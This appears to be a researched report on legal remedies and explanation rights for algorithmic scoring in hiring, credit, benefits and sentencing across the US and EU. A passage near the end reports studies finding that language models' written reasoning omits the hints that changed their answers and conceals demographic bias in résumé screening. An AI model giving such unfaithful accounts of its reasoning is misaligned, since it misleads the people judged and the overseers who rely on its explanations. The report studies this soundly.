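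A 2026 lawsuit over layoffs at Meta raises the same difficulty. When workers allege that a model chose them for dismissal, an employer can answer that managers made the choices. The workers don't have the scores, lists or messages that would show how they were chosen, and even a list ranked by software proves little if managers often departed from it. A model might also determine whom managers consider without determining whom they dismiss. For a disparate impact claim, the workers don't necessarily have to show that the model made the final decision, but they do have to identify a practice that caused the disparity, and that practice may not be the model.

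In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, two job seekers sued a company whose software rates how well applicants fit a job. They allege that Eightfold collects information about people and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 without following the rules for consumer reports. This claim does not depend on discriminatory intent or statistics. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that employers use to choose staff, as well as credit reports. Employers must get the applicant's permission, and must let the applicant see the report and dispute mistakes before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold denies the allegations and says that it works with data supplied by applicants and its customers.

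The plaintiffs have to prove that the score is a consumer report and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, but not that the score was biased or cost them a job. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in 2024 that such scores could qualify as consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, even without proof of financial loss, so a vendor that has scored millions of people could owe a large sum. However, a company could comply with all of these rules and still sell a biased score.

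### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While these cases were under way, the federal government turned against disparate impact, the theory that Mobley relies on. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it in civil rights enforcement. Two measures in 2026 went further, one on credit and one on employment.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. For decades Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral lending criterion could be unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Act does not recognise the effects test. A lender still breaks the law if it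 deliberately uses postcode to exclude an ethnic group, but it faces much less risk of federal enforcement if its learned model does so without anyone intending it.

The CFPB justifies the change by pointing to the wording of the Act, which has no equivalent of Title VII's phrase about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" people. Opponents answer that congressional committees expressly endorsed the *Griggs* approach when Congress amended the Act in 1976, and that regulators then applied it for almost half a century. Private borrowers can still sue and ask a court to read the Act differently, since American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith.

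On employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional. It argued that almost any hiring practice affects some group more than another, so disparate impact liability constantly pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

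The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. Under the opinion, employers would only need to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Claimants would have to offer facts from the start of a lawsuit to show that the practice itself caused the disparity. They would also have to prove that there is an alternative that has less impact and works just as well, taking cost into account.

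These limits would be especially hard to meet with a black-box model. A claimant usually needs the vendor's data to show what the tool does, but can obtain them only after the lawsuit has survived its first stage. If a dispute like the one over the American health programme arose in hiring, the requirement of an equally effective alternative might exclude even a case that clear. The fairer versions of that model were worse at finding expensive patients, so a defendant could say that the alternative was less effective. More fundamentally, a theory meant to uncover hidden intentions is of little use when a model has picked up a bias that nobody wanted, so Bathaee's problem would return in the one area of discrimination law that had been free of it.

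Critics can also point to *Griggs* itself, where the Supreme Court found liability even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the facts showed at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and that later decisions require a narrower reading. The Office's concern about race-based decisions does apply to algorithms. If a vendor adjusts a model's scores by race to equalise selection rates, the people who lose out could sue for intentional discrimination.

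The DOJ opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind judges. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that it leaves Title VII unchanged and that individuals can still bring disparate impact claims. According to The Employer Handbook, the EEOC had already stopped bringing such cases. So far, the main practical effect is therefore that people who cannot afford to sue have lost a public body that might have sued for them.

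Employers have had to decide how much weight to give the opinion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called it a risk to employers, who might relax their checks and then lose a private lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion complicates employers' decision whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that tell employers how to justify a selection procedure with an uneven impact. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports a planned effective date of January 2027.

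Age discrimination is largely outside this dispute. Age does not receive the same constitutional protection as race, and the Office of Legal Counsel says in a footnote that its opinion does not address age claims. The opinion's reasoning could therefore be used against the proposed race and sex classes in *Mobley*, but not against the age collective.

State laws also still apply. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, even unintentionally. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills reports. States can also act against lenders. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that included an underwriting model's use of the average default rate at an applicant's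 college. The state's attorney general said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, but the case settled, so no court tested the allegation. What rejected borrowers and job applicants can prove now depends more than before on where they live.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Bathaee rejected strict liability, under which a defendant must pay for harm even if it was not at fault. He argued that it could not encourage precautions against effects nobody can predict and would deter small firms. The European Union has nonetheless chosen strict liability for software. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put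 into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove intent or negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The vendor is the main defendant. A deployer that only uses the system is not liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies it outside the original vendor's control can become liable as if it had made the product. If a vendor's update substantially changes an old system after the start date, the new rules apply to the changed version.

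Two provisions deal directly with opacity. Under the first, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets, but secrecy alone is not a reason to refuse disclosure. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

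Disclosure may achieve little if a model is too complex even for experts. Under the other provision, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. According to the recitals, which set out the directive's purpose, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works or why its features make proof difficult. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour that several doctors later find obvious on the same scan. The patient could argue that a defect is likely without identifying what went wrong inside the model. The vendor could then rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the scan was of poor quality.

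The presumption lowers the standard of proof, but a patient in the health programme who missed out on extra care and became seriously ill would still have to show that the score probably made the difference. This could be hard because doctors had the final say on most enrolments. The vendor also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

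The greatest limit is the list of damage the directive covers. It includes death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, loss of property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. The list leaves out many of the most common harms from scoring people.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient's illness gets worse | Yes, as personal injury |
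| An error in an app destroys a family's photos | Yes, as loss of private data |
| The same error destroys a company's customer records | No, because the data are professional |
| A vendor's fraud model wrongly flags a person, who develops a diagnosed depression | Possibly, as harm to mental health |
| A screening tool wrongly rejects an applicant, who loses wages | No, because the loss is purely financial |
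| A credit model offers one ethnic group worse terms | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap by covering fault-based lawsuits, including discrimination claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

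Rejected applicants in Europe therefore have to rely on equality law and national rules. Equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact and requires no intent. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The European Court of Justice applied a similar principle in the 1989 *Danfoss* case, in which employees could not tell how a company calculated individual pay supplements. The court held that if a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. An applicant facing a black-box hiring tool could make a similar argument, but would first need the selection rates, which only the employer or vendor is likely to have.

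## Can the people affected get an explanation they can use?

Most people who are turned down because of a model's output will never sue, but many will want to know why. A useful explanation lets them check the data, contest the decision or act differently next time. Chesterman points out that regulators may approve a drug because trials show that it works, even if nobody is sure how. Judges, by contrast, have to give reasons, and appeal courts check those reasons for errors. American constitutional law, American credit law and European data protection law each give some people a right to reasons for a model's output. The usefulness of those reasons depends partly on whether anyone can work them out correctly.

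### Due process in three American cases

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. "Property" can include welfare benefits and many public-sector jobs. Due process generally entitles people to know the grounds for a decision and to have a fair chance to contest it. In 2016 and 2017, three courts had to decide what due process required when the people affected could not inspect the scores used.

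Eric Loomis asked for a new sentence because the judge had cited his COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. He argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It noted that the report in his file listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12), and that he could have pointed out any mistakes. He had also seen the same copy as the judge.

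Loomis could not check how the program weighed those answers, and the court did not know either. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court still approved the use of gender, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry written warnings, for instance that the formula is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this, although a defendant can hardly disprove such a statement. The ruling therefore gives judges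 a reason to be cautious without giving defendants an explanation of their scores.

Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district rated them with software from the company SAS, which compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. SAS divided the difference by its standard error and put teachers with a ratio below −2 in the lowest category. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores.

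SAS kept the formula secret even from the district, which never audited the scores. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access than any teacher. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge in Texas compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had been fired over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The judge agreed that the teachers also needed a way to test the accuracy of their scores, but he did not think SAS had to reveal its formula. He wrote that if a public body cannot reconcile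 a secret algorithm with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact.

The judge had only refused to end the case before trial, so this was not a final victory. The district settled that October. It paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The teachers had also argued that the scores were a poor measure of teaching, and Education Week (2017) reports that teachers of English-language learners were among those at risk of lower scores. The judge rejected the teachers' argument, saying that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On his reasoning, a teacher may demand proof that the district calculated a score correctly, but not that the score measures good teaching.

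The third case concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for care that lets them live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and software turned the answers into an annual budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made other similar adjustments. Anyone could have followed this calculation, but when the state cut people's budgets, it called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them.

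The lawsuit made the details public. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho found that the state had started with 3,512 records but built the tool on 733, largely because many of the others contained errors or gaps. State officials estimated that 10 to 15% of participants would get too little money, but they had never checked how many actually did. Staff used to reconsider budgets by hand, which raised 62% of them, but the state had abolished that step. The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits.

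Of the three decisions, this one gives the most detail on what makes an explanation usable. An appeals court had already ruled that a notice must tell people why their budget has fallen, in enough detail for them to prepare a response. The state's third version of the notice still failed because it would have let an assessor tick a box confirming that she had "verified" an improvement in someone's abilities, without saying how.

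The court also recognised that many participants could not have used even a perfect notice. Almost 39% had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the letter. The court therefore ordered the state to plan how to find each participant a competent helper before confirming any cut. Other plans had to set written standards for appeals, let participants use their assessment booklets as evidence, and provide for regular tests of the tool. The ACLU of Idaho says that the state has still not introduced a fair system, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

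Much of the difference between the outcomes comes from how the score was used. Loomis's judge could point to other reasons for the sentence, but Houston had made the score a ground for dismissal, and Idaho's software set the amount of money directly. None of these rulings binds courts nationwide. They also would not help the applicants in the hiring example if the employer is a private company, because constitutional due process restrains only the government.

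### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a private lender that turns down a consumer to state the specific principal reasons, either straight away or on request. The lender must name the factors that lowered the applicant's score, such as a short credit history or high debts relative to income, rather than just say that the score was too low. It does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, or how much the applicant would need to improve.

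The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders must give the reasons for their decisions even if their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form if it was not the real one. The bureau withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn at the same time.

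The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's withdrawal of its guidance did not change lenders' legal duty, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The consumer law group NCLC notes that the bureau did not dispute the content of the documents and withdrew them because its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance. A lender that uses a black-box model must therefore still give accurate reasons for denying credit, but a borrower who receives vague reasons can no longer point to an official statement that a model's complexity is no defence.

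The official commentary on Regulation B still covers credit scoring, though it was written with simpler systems in mind. It allows a lender to find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant on each factor with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed. The lender may choose either comparison, and the two can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

### The European right to an explanation

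In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both public bodies and private companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision that software makes alone, unless a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

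SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that none of this applied to its scores because the lenders that use them make the decisions. The National Law Review reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it a determining role in granting credit. The CJEU left a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

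Without this ruling, a rejected borrower could have been left without a useful explanation, because the bank would have had to explain a score it did not understand, while the agency that understood the score would have had no duty to explain it. The same reasoning could apply to the vendor of a hiring tool if recruiters nearly always follow its scores. It is less clear how often recruiters would have to depart from those scores for the vendor to avoid the duty to explain.

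On 27 February 2025, the court addressed what the explanation should contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the same period so she could check her own.

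The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a form that is concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand it. The company must give an explanation even when the calculation is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

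A company that considers the information a trade secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Even so, the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) hopes that companies which prepare a simple explanation can avoid disclosing anything more technical.

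A simple explanation is hard for the recipient to verify. The Austrian customer knew something was wrong because her good score did not fit the refusal, and the CJEU said Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. If the company had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would have had much less reason to doubt it.

Both judgments interpret Article 22 in its original wording. In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article so that companies could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the change. It would affect when companies may automate a decision but leave the right to meaningful information in place.

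### Two methods, one rejection

Suppose the tool in the hiring example starts at 40 points and adds 5 for each of ten required skills it finds on a résumé. It subtracts 30 if the résumé shows a career gap of more than a year, a degree that is more than 20 years old, or both. Applicants with more than 50 points go forward. A real tool would be far more complicated, but with one this simple we can check the explanations against its actual rules.

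One applicant, aged 52, lists six skills, has a two-year gap and graduated 30 years ago. Her score is 40 + 30 − 30 = 40, so the tool rejects her.

Feature attribution explains a score by dividing it among the features. It needs a comparison, such as a successful applicant with eight skills, no gap and a recent degree. That person scores 80, which leaves a difference of 40 points to explain. One method changes each of the rejected applicant's features on its own and records how many points she gains. Another calculates Shapley values, an idea from game theory, by changing the features one after another in every possible order and averaging the points each one adds. SHAP, a widely used software package, estimates these values for large models.

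| Feature | Rejected applicant | Successful applicant | Points gained if only this changes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required skills | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Career gap over a year | Yes | No | 0 | 15 |
| Degree over 20 years old | Yes | No | 0 | 15 |
| Sum | | | 10 | 40 |

If she changes only the gap, her score stays the same because the old degree still triggers the deduction. Changing only the degree has no effect either, because the gap still triggers it. The one-at-a-time method therefore gives missing skills as the only reason. The Shapley method splits the 30 points regained by changing both features equally between them, which makes missing skills the least important reason. Neither result is wrong. The results also depend on the comparison, since missing skills would count for nothing next to a successful applicant who also had six. Real models have the same problem.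 *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often disagree about which features mattered most, and that practitioners have no settled way to choose between them.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, much as the CJEU suggested. The employer could truthfully tell the applicant that with nine skills instead of six, she would have scored 55, enough to go forward. This is easy to understand, reveals little about the formula and gives her something to work on. But she would also have scored 70 with the same six skills if she had had no gap and a recent degree. From that version she would learn that the tool penalises old degrees, which are a proxy for age, and she might take it to a lawyer. The employer decides which version she gets. A company can choose or even design explanations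 that make a model look better than it is.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use interpretable models instead of black boxes. These models are simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation of a black box can only approximate it. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

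Rudin considers it largely a myth that simple models are less accurate when the data come in meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of past offences. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from a Florida county, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Loomis could have quickly checked his own result if Wisconsin had used a similar list.

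The argument is weaker for images, sound and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. An employer that wanted a points table for résumés would first have to turn each one into columns, and might lose information that helps identify good applicants. If it did, it would wrongly reject more people, though it could tell each of them exactly why. Rudin also concedes that good interpretable models can take more work and expertise to build. Vendors have little incentive to do this work if they make their money from a secret formula.

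A model that everyone can read can still be unfair. Rudin's three rules treat young men more harshly than young women, Michigan's false fraud findings came from fixed rules, and Idaho's tool only added and subtracted. A one-line formula that ranked patients by expected cost would repeat the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the American health programme. Such faults are easier to find in a simple model, but only if someone with access looks for them, which in Idaho took a lawsuit.

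### Reasons written by language models

A large language model can easily write a reason for each rejection in plain English, but the résumé tests by Roy and colleagues gave grounds to doubt such explanations. Two experiments from 2025 tested more directly whether the reasons models give include what influenced their answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Much more capable models have replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date, but the study shows that detailed and sensible reasoning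 can omit what decided the answer.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models the same résumés under names that suggested different races and sexes. When the instructions included realistic details about the company and told the model to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. An employer that sent such reasoning to a rejected applicant in Europe would probably fall short of the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard, because the reasoning would not describe the principles the model actually applied.

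The researchers found the bias by changing the names on the résumés and counting the results, a large-scale counterfactual test that did not rely on what the models wrote about themselves. A rejected applicant cannot run the same test, because it requires many résumés and access to the employer's model and instructions.

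## What checks does the law require before deployment?

Unlike rejected applicants, vendors and employers could test a hiring tool before deployment by changing the names on résumés. Whether the law requires this or any other risk review depends on where they operate.

| Law or guidance | Who must act | Main check before use | Start | Highest usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Vendors and some deployers | Risk management, testing, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
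| Colorado's 2024 Act | Vendors and deployers | Reasonable care, impact assessment | Never took effect | $20,000 per violation |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Vendors and deployers | Documentation and notice | 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Independent bias audit | July 2023 | $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
| California's privacy rules | Larger businesses | Risk assessment | 2026 for new uses, end of 2027 for existing ones | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
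| US bank guidance | Banks | Validation of models | April 2026 | None |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or decisions about public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check. A vendor can exempt a listed system by concluding that it poses no significant risk, but must document that conclusion and register the system. Systems that profile people, as most hiring scores do, do not qualify for this exemption.

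Under the amended law, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a vendor must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand. Its data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The vendor must also check the data for biases and state what they are supposed to measure. In the American health programme, this last duty would have forced the vendor to write down that it was using cost to stand for medical need, and a reviewer might then have questioned that choice.

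The vendor must then write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the system complies, and instructions that let deployers interpret its output. The system must keep logs automatically. Its design must allow a person to override or stop it and help that person guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

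Before selling the system, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets all these requirements. Vendors of hiring tools and credit scores do this assessment themselves. Outside bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products that already needed their approval. A vendor that has misunderstood its own model could therefore repeat the mistake in its assessment, and the mistake might go unnoticed at least until an authority asks for the file.

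Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and in what way, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies this requirement to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city that scores welfare recipients would have to do the assessment. The private employer in the hiring example would not have to, but data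 protection law would probably require a similar assessment focused on personal data.

The fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover applies to a list of duties that does not include the impact assessment. For most deployers, the penalty for skipping the assessment will depend on national law.

### Why the European duties are late

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect a week before that date, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

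According to the regulation, the delay is due to missing technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. Standards matter because the Act's terms are vague. A vendor has to decide when data are "sufficiently representative" and how much remaining risk is acceptable. If it follows an official harmonised standard, it is legally presumed to comply, which removes much of the guesswork.

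In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards organisations to develop these standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they missed the first deadline, April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. Parliament's research service has since updated that timeline. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

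The amendment also clarifies a large exemption for older systems. If a vendor sells one unit of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, 2 August 2030. This gives vendors a reason to rush products out in 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the products fairer. It is unclear whether retraining a model every year, as Rotterdam did, would count as a significant change.

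One part of the amendment should make checks easier. Vendors and deployers often need data on ethnicity or health to find out whether a model disadvantages a group, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The amendment lets them use it, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. Deployers may use the data this way, but they have no duty to look for bias.

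Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", giving the EU more time without fixing the law. People who want the duties enforced object instead to the delay, which makes applicants and borrowers wait at least 16 months longer for protections that legislators had already agreed.

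### Colorado repeals its law before it starts

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind, Senate Bill 24-205. It required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed the law once, to 30 June 2026, and kept trying to revise it. On 27 April 2026 a federal court blocked its enforcement while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement 17 days later, so the 2024 Act never took effect.

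The Colorado General Assembly replaced the state's AI Act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. The legislature dropped risk-management programmes and impact assessments, among other requirements, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
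|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Deployer's risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Yes, every year and after major changes | No |
| Vendor's documentation for deployers | Yes | Yes, in a shorter form |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes |
| Information after an unfavourable decision | The principal reasons | The tool's role, with details of the data on request |
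| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The 2026 Act gives people more information about a tool's use but doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool is fair. A vendor must disclose "known" limitations and risks. A vendor that has never compared selection rates by age may have no known age problem to disclose, so the duty could discourage testing.

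Most of the Act does not apply to health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, so a hospital that used a cost-based score to choose patients for extra care would usually only have to tell them in general terms that it uses advanced technology. The Act also excludes activities related to fraud prevention. A state agency could try to use this exclusion for a system like MiDAS, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people in Michigan of fraud, although the Act expressly covers decisions about public benefits.

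Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's new duties. Before going to court, the office must normally give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. That requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act in its first budget year, assuming the department would need 0.4 of an additional employee.

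The attorney general's rules will largely determine how many tools the Act covers. A tool is covered if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Draft rules from August 2026 offered two versions of this test. Both would presume influence in certain circumstances and let the deployer rebut that by showing that a person exercised independent judgment. The second version considers, among other things, whether the person had the authority to change the decision, which a recruiter can have but almost never use. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, companies could escape the Act more easily under this version.

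Colorado's attorney general circulated a revised draft of the rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect, as the deadline for adopting final rules. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, have asked for stronger rules, while business groups want narrower ones and more time.

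### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower than either Colorado Act but has been in force for much longer. Since July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

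The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants could cite the figures in a discrimination lawsuit. The audit also leaves out age, so an auditor could review the tool in the hiring example every year without calculating the ratio of 0.70 between older and younger applicants.

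An employer also decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rules, the law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally important factors does not need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer with no report might not have used a covered tool. They called this "null compliance".

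The city department responsible for enforcement found even less. It reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, which were unlikely to reveal much because applicants who receive no notice may not know that a tool scored them.

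### California's risk assessments and the banks' guidance

California regulates automated decisions through privacy law. Its rules apply to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $27 million. Before such a business uses automated technology for a significant decision about someone's job, credit, housing, education or health care, it must carry out a risk assessment. It must describe the system's logic and limitations, the expected benefits and the possible harm to people's privacy, including discrimination. The business itself weighs the risks against the benefits, and the stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the use if the risks are greater.

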